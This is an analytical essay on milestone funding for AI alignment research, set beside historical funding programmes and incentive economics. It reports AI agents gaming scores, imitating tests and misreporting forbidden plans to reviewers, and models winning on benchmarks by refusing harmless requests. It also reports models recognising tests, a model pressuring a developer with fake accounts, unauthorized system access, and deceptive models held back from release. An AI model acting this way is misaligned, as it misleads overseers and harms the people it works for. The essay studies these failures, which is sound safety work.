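Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so owed something to luck. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent that scored zero because it had neglected one benchmark could see this and try again. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's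 proposals. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

The study does establish that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. But the agents did not explore very widely. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. This supports Ngo's worry that a score draws people away from new ideas, although it also shows that an old idea may be enough. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model rated as surprising, the scores were as good or better. In the Petri audits, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

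### Higher scores without safer models

The same study shows what might have happened with a simpler milestone. Chen and colleagues ran one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it closed 2 percent and minus 12 percent, so it made the model worse on the second.

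They repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Each team raised its score, but its winning method made almost no difference on average on three other tests.

A model can also score well on such benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods because they made models refuse harmless requests. On one of these benchmarks, the rejected methods had closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for the accepted methods. In the worst case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. A nearly useless model could therefore have passed a milestone based on that benchmark alone.

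Adding a limit on refusals helped, but the agents worked up to the limit. In a week-long run on a larger model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that refused too much scored 48.0. The winning method's average refusal rating was slightly worse than the limit, and it passed only because the check allowed for measurement error. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A decline in every run is unlikely to be chance, but every winning method passed the capability checks because they could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

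For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, using Petri's scale from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving up to the middle of the ranking made the models much safer, but going from there to the top made little difference. This looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that these small models may instead have been close to the safest behavior they could learn, or that safety may have kept improving too slowly to detect with four methods per problem. Under any of these explanations, a funder who paid in proportion to the score would have paid the most for the gains from the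 middle of the ranking to the top, which improved safety the least.

Petri was a useful check on the small models because the agents had not been optimizing for it. In another experiment, the agent was optimizing for its score on a Petri audit. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 percent of the gap on the audit, close to the released model's 72 percent. That is impressive for so few examples, but it is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models because the agent was trying to raise that score.

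### How often the agents cheated

AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent gamed the score by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher result by chance. In the others, agents made training data that imitated the tests, or misreported a forbidden plan, describing it in innocent terms to get it past the reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its problem, but none of the 39 became a winning method.

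The true rate may be higher, because 2.4 percent is only what the monitors caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could avoid detection more often, and its records would show fewer problems.

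Researchers outside Anthropic have had similar trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and there was no obvious way to predict when they would. The metrics also often failed to capture what the task was meant to achieve. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

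### Judging research without a score

A funder could avoid some of these problems by asking experts which research is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge research, and in the process measured how much the experts agree.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that human experts would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

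The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs. The other 18 models scored close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing. Even the 60 percent is doubtful, because there were so few pairs that each result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would still have reached 60 percent about two times in five. In Fable 5's favor, its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason.

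Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Research proposals have no clear measure of success, and they note that most efforts to automate research have focused on fields that do, such as mathematics and software engineering.

*TASTE* may underestimate both people and machines. A commenter calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models could not search the web. The benchmark also measures opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. *TastyBench*, an earlier test of research judgment, judged papers by how quickly they gathered citations. This measure doesn't require experts, but Italy's experience suggests it would become less reliable if researchers' funding depended on it.

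A numerical score is more tempting when expert judgment is unreliable. A funder whose experts disagree about half the time can hardly defend a decision by citing one of them, but a score is the same whoever reads it. Unreliable judgment also makes the score more dangerous, because nobody can reliably tell when it has stopped reflecting good research. In DARPA's translation program, anyone who knew the story could see that "the city of penalty" was a bad translation of Baquba, whatever the score, but a flawed alignment method may not look wrong to anyone.

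Suppose 100 methods pass a milestone, 20 of them only by exploiting the test. A reviewer who judges each method correctly 60 percent of the time would reject 12 of those 20, but also 32 of the 80 good ones. Of the 56 methods left, 8 would still be exploits. The review would reduce the share of exploits only from 20 percent to 14 percent, and the funder would lose two-fifths of the good methods.

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need good judgment if they can run enough cheap experiments. The August results support this where a good test exists. But this approach depends entirely on the test, so Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

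Running more experiments also helps less if they share the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince people a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. In a post about the paper with the same title, they explain that agents built from the same model, with the same training and methods, will tend to make the same errors. If five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on one faulty assumption, that chance could be 1 in 10. The funder would see five passed milestones in both cases.

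## A developer's claim of low misalignment risk, reviewed by METR in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic rated as low the risk that its AI models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The case is much like a milestone review, because Anthropic reported on the alignment of its own models and an outside body, METR, checked the report. Anthropic is a company, though, and no government agency had set it a milestone. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In October it agreed that the risk was probably low, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher one.

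### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, 2026. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, but noted that the evidence could plausibly still support the earlier rating.

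To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model would need harmful aims, the ability to act on them unnoticed, and a way past the company's safeguards. Anthropic made eight claims that together cover all three. One is that it had considered the right threats, and the table lists the others.

| Subject | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low expected harm |
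| Severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior | Very unlikely |
| Severe, undetected misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low expected harm |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior | Somewhat likely |
| Misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low risk |

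The safeguards include automated monitoring of the models' activity inside the company, isolated computing environments, and reviews of the code the models write. Anthropic was least confident in these safeguards against the worst case, a model with thoroughly harmful aims that nobody had noticed. Its argument for that case depends heavily on such a model not existing.

Anthropic had four kinds of evidence against severe, undetected misalignment. It thought that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' alignment made such misalignment "unlikely", and that its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its review of how it had trained the current models made it "somewhat unlikely". It judged that all four together made it "very unlikely".

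That step is sound only if the four kinds of evidence can fail separately. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, could undermine two of them at once. If Anthropic's models behave well because they recognize a test, both its assessment of the current models and its experience with earlier ones are too favorable. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation, writing that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

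### What METR accepted

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on interviews, written answers and other internal documents.

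Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording and part of the methodology in response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, but did not change the conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. To sabotage its developer's safety research, a model might have to alter code over several weeks, hide the changes from experienced engineers, and keep the plan out of the written reasoning that monitors read. The risk from a model that can't do this is low, even if the model is misaligned.

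Independent testing gives this argument some support. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. But METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. Research ability is also only a rough guide to how well a model could carry out secret sabotage.

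An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, so METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is little evidence about their successors. Such an argument would also be a poor basis for a milestone, because a funder who paid for a "low risk" rating could end up paying for a weak model, whether or not the team had learned anything about alignment. Safety benchmarks that reward capability have the opposite problem.

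### Why the evidence was "far from adequate"

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They questioned the sensitivity of the company's methods, meaning whether the methods would have given a worse result if the risk had been higher. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its March review of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened.

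A dispute between Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute shows why this is hard to settle. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the company and the institute disagree about whether better training made these models safer or they realized they were being tested. If they realized it, the test no longer measures how safe they are.

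Training can also weaken the evidence that monitors rely on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several lapses described in Anthropic's report. In one, training had exposed the models' written reasoning to "grading pressure". If a grader can see a model's reasoning, training may reward reasoning that looks good, and a monitor who later reads it for signs of bad intentions will learn less. This is Goodhart's law applied to a safeguard. In another lapse, agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for disclosing such lapses, provided it had not left out the worst.

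Anthropic's public version of the report left out examples that were in the internal version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in it.

This was misreporting only if Anthropic left the examples out to make its result look better, which is unclear. Anthropic gave METR the full version and let it publish its criticism, which a company mainly trying to hide weak monitoring would not do. It might also have had good reasons for keeping the details of its monitoring private. Either way, the public was misled about the strength of the monitoring, and found out only because someone else had read both versions.

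### A true claim and a test that could expose a false one

Anthropic's claim may well have been true, but a funder learns little from a favorable result that would probably have appeared anyway. Suppose a funder thinks, before any assessment, that there is a 90 percent chance that a model's risk is low. The team's assessment gives a favorable result for 95 percent of low-risk models, but also for 80 percent of high-risk ones. After a favorable result, the chance that the risk is low is:

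(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 91 percent

The assessment has raised the chance by one percentage point. If it had passed only 10 percent of high-risk models, the same result would have raised it to almost 99 percent.

The funder would not see the difference in the track record for some time, because claims based on the weak assessment will be right about nine times in ten as long as most models are low-risk. The funder would discover the weakness only when a dangerous model passed.

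Anthropic's search for security incidents is a real example of a check that missed something. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

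Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had published its assessment of that model's sabotage risk in February without knowing about the incident.

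Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This search provides better evidence than the first, partly because finding the known incidents showed that the method could detect that kind of problem. It provides weaker evidence about subtler problems, and it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

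Someone also has to decide whether an incident counts as misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals". A milestone that limited the number of misalignment incidents would give a team a strong reason to prefer the letter's explanation.

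### How far an outside reviewer can help

METR's access soon improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. According to the headline, Anthropic also cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and used that right heavily in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was commercially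 sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off".

METR's greater access therefore did not give the public more evidence. Outsiders had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

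METR's willingness to call a report "far from adequate" counts against the idea that it is too friendly with the company to criticize it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its opinion, whereas DARPA can stop paying a quantum computing company whose claims do not convince the government's experts.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also act on its own tests. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1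 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could detect at least some misalignment, since a model failed them. It also shows that an internal threshold can stop a release that a company had commercial reasons to want. Anthropic's "low" rating is not comparable evidence about its methods, because a safe model would get a favorable result from either a good test or an insensitive one.

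Outsiders still cannot tell what score OpenAI's threshold required, how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the company had set the threshold before it saw the results. They also cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, would have passed. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so there may be other failures that outsiders have not heard about.

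OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may be better aligned, but a passing result is less informative after repeated attempts. If a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing a set of tests and a company tries five such models, the chance that at least one passes is 41 percent, assuming their results are independent. Outsiders would need to know how many versions the company had tested and whether it had trained any of them on problems resembling the tests.

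Holding back a release may also leave much of the risk in place. Anthropic considers a catastrophe from public use of its models unlikely compared with one from use inside the company, where models can work on AI research. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe in both settings, but the decision it announced was about release.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company that sets its own threshold is both performer and program manager, so it can change the standard as ARPA-E's staff can, but without a funder who can question the change.

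## What the cases have in common, and what the economics of incentives explains

In each of the eight cases, somebody's funding or standing depended on a measure that stood in for a goal.

| Case | Goal | Measure | Who measured | What was rewarded | What the teams did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech program, 1971–76 | Machines that understand speech | Under 10% semantic error with 1,000 words | Largely the teams | A second phase of funding | Met the target with a restrictive grammar | No second phase, but the methods lasted |
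| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A vehicle that can scout a battlefield | Speed and distance in demonstrations | DARPA, on the contractor's test site | Continued funding | Built what the next demonstration needed | Most demonstrations passed, research crowded out |
| DARPA speech and translation tests | Usable transcripts and translations | Word errors, later human corrections | NIST | Another year of funding | Tuned their systems to the score | Steady progress, missed targets forgiven |
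| ARPA-E | New energy technology | Milestones set for each project | The teams, then program directors | Continued funding | Renegotiated milestones | Few projects stopped early |
| Publication-based funding | Good science | Papers and citations | Universities, governments and databases | Grants and promotions | Published more, cited compatriots more | More papers, quality disputed |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | A quantum computer worth its cost | Expert reviews, then hardware tests | DARPA's evaluation team | Promotion and up to $300 million | Submitted designs and plans | Six companies in the last stage, no such computer yet |
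| Alignment research by AI agents | Safer AI models | Share of a benchmark gap closed | Anthropic | A higher score | Tried 1,601 methods, cheated in at least 2.4% | Safer small models, little gain near the top of the ranking |
| Anthropic's risk report | Low risk from misalignment | The company's own rating | Anthropic, reviewed by METR | Reputation | Rated its own risk low | METR agreed, but doubted the methods |

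Judging from the records, outright misreporting appears to have played a small part. More often, teams worked honestly on whatever the funder measured and had less effort left for everything else. Gaming was clearest where the rules made the number easy to raise, as Italy's did by counting self-citations.

The funders' decisions were only loosely related to the results. DARPA ended its speech program after a team had met the target, and canceled the Autonomous Land Vehicle after it had passed most of its demonstrations. But DARPA gave BBN extra money after poor results in Chinese translation, and ARPA-E let most projects with red ratings continue. Most economic models of incentives assume that payment depends on measured performance, so they explain the teams' behavior better than the funders'.

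### One measured task among several

Economists call the funder a principal and the team an agent. Their standard model once gave the agent a single task, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the agent several tasks, which the principal could measure with different accuracy. Pay then also affected how the agent divided attention among the tasks.

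One of their examples is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. They assume that a job done with no care is worthless, and that the builder is equally willing to spend an hour on either task. They also assume that people like working up to a point, so the builder will do some work without a bonus.

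With a fixed payment, the builder is willing to divide that work however the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, every hour of care costs the builder part of the bonus, so the builder stops taking care and the job loses its value. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

The general result is less extreme. The case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the other tasks competing for the same time get harder to measure. This fits the Autonomous Land Vehicle well, because demonstrations and long-term vision research competed for the same engineers' time.

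Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has another remedy besides weaker rewards. A principal should give the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to a second, and use strong incentives only for the first agent. DARPA ended up with something similar when it paid for NavLab, which had no yearly milestones, alongside Martin Marietta's vehicle.

An agent who owns an asset already has a reason to look after its long-term value, so the principal can safely offer stronger rewards for short-term output. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A quantum computing company is more like the franchisee because it will own any useful machine it builds. It therefore has less to gain from passing DARPA's tests with a design that will never work, at least if its owners plan to stay until a useful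 machine could be built. Martin Marietta, by contrast, was building a vehicle for which the Army had no formal requirement.

### How much a distorted measure costs

The economist George Baker developed a way to express how badly a measure fits a goal. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version. A team chooses how much effort to put into each of several actions, and the list of these amounts is a. Another list, f, gives the value that one unit of each action adds for the funder, and g gives what each unit adds to the measure:

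value = f·a

measure = g·a

cost of effort = |a|²/2

Here f·a means multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of the efforts. The funder pays a bonus of b for each unit of the measure. The team then does best by choosing a = bg, which means that it works on each action in proportion to its effect on the measure. The surplus, or value minus cost, is:

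surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is highest when b = f·g/|g|², which leaves a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the funder could pay for value directly, the team would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the funder and team achieve together:

share = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows. Baker used its cosine to measure how well a performance measure fits the goal, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) showed that the squared cosine equals the share of surplus.

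A simplified version of the Autonomous Land Vehicle has two actions, getting the vehicle along the test road and developing vision that works on other roads. If they are equally valuable, f = (1,1). A demonstration measures only the first, so g = (1,0). The best bonus is 1, and the team puts one unit of effort into the test road and none into other roads. The surplus is 1/2 instead of the possible 1, because no bonus based on this measure gives the team a reason to work on other roads.

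Adding an action that raises only the measured result, such as using a program that assumes the road is flat because the test road is, gives f = (1,1,0) and g = (1,0,1). The best bonus falls to 1/2 because half of the effort it induces is now useless, and only a quarter of the surplus remains.

| What the funder pays for | Bonus | Measured result | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
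| Value itself | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Test road only, g = (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Test road with a trick, g = (1,0,1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same, with the bonus left at 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the funder has not noticed the trick and still pays the old bonus. The measured result is 2, twice what the same bonus would produce without the trick, but the work is worth no more than it costs.

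Nobody has estimated f and g for the real vehicle, so these numbers only illustrate how the losses arise. If NIST, as a neutral tester, had tested the vehicle on a road the team had never seen, the trick would have stopped working and g would have gone back to (1,0). The surplus would have doubled from a quarter to a half, and DARPA could have safely doubled the bonus. To recover the other half, DARPA would have had to measure driving on many kinds of road.

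The squared cosine is exact only if the actions are equally hard and effort on one does not make another easier or harder. In Budde's example, work on each of two tasks makes the other easier, which raises the share of the surplus that a measure achieves from half to three-quarters. The vehicle's early demonstrations may have helped research in this way, but later ones mostly hindered it.

Baker's model also shows that a measure can rise and fall with the goal and still be a poor one to reward, a point that is often missed. A company's earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager paid for earnings may still neglect the company's future. As Gibbons puts it, "alignment is more important than noise". Faster computers in the 1980s would have raised both the speed of demonstrations and the quality of vision research. A funder who saw the two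 improve together could easily have mistaken this for evidence that paying for speed would produce better research.

A milestone differs from this model because it usually pays all or nothing. A team that has passed has no reason to do more until the next milestone, and a team that is close has a strong reason to gain the last few points in any way it can. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. Anthropic's AI agents similarly worked right up to the limit on refusals.

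### Progress that only the team can see

Baker's funder can observe the measure, but in a long research project the funder may know only what the team reports. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners had encountered false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

The model describes a project that needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Everyone can see the second because it completes the project, but only the team knows whether it has made the first. The team can also secretly spend the project's money on itself, which makes a breakthrough less likely.

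A single final deadline works badly here. A team that still needs both breakthroughs shortly before the deadline has little hope of finishing, so it stops trying but keeps spending. The funder could threaten to end any project that has not reported the first breakthrough by an earlier date, but then every team would report one, whether or not it had made it.

The best contract in the model starts with guaranteed funding up to a "soft deadline", when the funder asks about progress. If the team reports the first breakthrough, it gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. If it does not, it goes on probation, and the funder may cancel the project at random until the team reports progress.

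The short time limit discourages false reports. Suppose an honest team averages one breakthrough a year, with a breakthrough equally likely on any day. The table shows the team's chance of finishing.

| Time allowed after the report | One breakthrough left (true report) | Two left (false report) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 39% | 9% |
| Two years | 86% | 59% |

A team that lies about its progress to get two more years has a good chance of finishing anyway, but if the lie gets it only six months, it will probably fail. The risk of cancellation during probation gives a team that has made progress a reason to report it promptly.

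Green and Taylor also found that the funder gains if reporting takes the team a little effort, so ARPA-E's long quarterly reports may be useful even when nobody reads every page. The funder also gains if the first stage is moderately harder than the second, but loses by keeping the team from knowing its own progress.

None of the agencies in the eight cases is known to have canceled projects at random, which would be hard to defend to a legislature. Green and Taylor argue that vague penalties for late reports, such as those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), have a similar effect. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model in which the funder should respond to a setback late in a project by choosing at random between cancellation and more time. If the funder cannot commit to choosing at random, it grants more time. ARPA-E's staff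 acted similarly, often extending projects and rarely ending them.

The model depends on the funder being able to see whether the project is finished. A funder can do this for a battery, and could for a useful quantum computer, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI model is aligned. A short deadline cannot expose a false report of progress if nobody can tell whether the last stage has succeeded.

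A funder can rely on judgment when a contract cannot specify everything that matters. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece, paid about half of a worker's earnings as a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and innovation. Gibbons calls this a relational contract. No court can enforce it, so it lasts only while both sides value their reputations more than what they could gain by breaking it. ARPA-E's flexible milestones are similar, but its directors serve three-year terms, so a team may not expect to work with the same director long enough for reputation to matter much.

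### Keeping the weights uncertain

A funder that uses several measures can also keep their weights secret. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. A magazine that ranks US law schools publishes its weights, and some schools have tried to improve their rank by reducing full-time enrollment to raise their median test score and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

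Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyzed a team with two tasks. Only the team knows which task is easier for it, and the funder wants a balance of both. If the funder publishes a formula that pays a fixed rate for each task, the team concentrates too much on the easier one. Letting the team choose among such formulas does not solve the problem, but the funder can announce two formulas, each favoring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random after the team has done the work.

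For example, one formula might give 90 percent of the weight to the first task and 10 percent to the second, and the other might do the reverse. A team that puts ten units of effort into the first task scores 9 under the first formula and 1 under the second. A team that puts five into each task scores 5 under both. The average is the same, but a team that dislikes risk will prefer the certain 5.

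The funder has to pay more for that certainty, because the team still bears some extra risk and will want to be compensated for it. Ederer and colleagues found that random weights do worse than published ones if the team has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if it is not risk-averse enough, or if the funder has little need for balance between the tasks. Random weights do better when, for instance, the team strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate.

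None of the eight cases is a clear test of this idea, and several would have been poor candidates for it. Random weights can balance only tasks that the funder measures, so they would not have helped with the vision research that no demonstration tested. In Lithuania, the people who wrote the rules also benefited from them, so the rules could hardly have been kept secret from them. A large company with many contracts may not worry much about one risky payment. An AI agent told to maximize its expected score would have no reason to prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 9 or 1.

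Anthropic's researchers achieved balance more simply, by combining the benchmark results with a geometric mean. The agents knew this rule, which gave them a reason to improve every benchmark without adding uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues did not compare random weights with such rules. They considered only formulas that add up the results, partly because people can find more complicated ones hard to understand.

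### Tolerating early failure

Even a perfect measure can discourage good research if the funder applies it too soon. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models an agent's choice between a familiar method and an untested one over two periods. The untested method is more likely to fail at first, but if it succeeds, the agent learns that it is better and can use it again in the second period.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds in 80 percent of years, and the new one has a 70 percent chance of working every year and a 30 percent chance of never working. A team that tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.64 successes in two years. A team that stays with the familiar method can expect 1.60, so the new method is worth trying. But if the funder ends every project that fails in its first year, the team can expect 1.40 successes with the new method and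 1.44 with the familiar one, so it does better to stay with the familiar method.

Manso concluded that the best way to pay for exploration is to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and to reward success later. A team that starts badly and finishes well should earn more than one that does the reverse. The funder also has to commit to this plan in advance and give the team prompt feedback. In the model, the threat of cancellation discourages laziness but also discourages experiments.

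Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions in a laboratory with 379 people. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, recipe, color and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The most profitable location was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there could expect some bad rounds first.

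The researchers randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. The table covers the five main groups.

| Pay | People | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits of the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but ending after round 10 if profits were low, with compensation | 78 | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| The same as the first, but ending after round 10 if profits were low, without compensation | 71 | 45% |
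| Half the profits of all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |

People paid only for later profits explored most. In the first ten rounds, they chose a location outside the business district 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people paid for every round. They were also more systematic than people on a fixed wage, with about 82 percent carefully recording their choices and profits, compared with 55 percent. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit, and compensation restored about half of that loss.

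Random assignment makes this good evidence about the timing of rewards, but the task was much simpler than research. A session lasted about an hour, and the experimenters ensured that a better location existed. They also set the profit needed to avoid an early end low enough that people could reach it without exploring. Profit was both the measure and the goal, so the experiment did not test the effects of a distorted measure.

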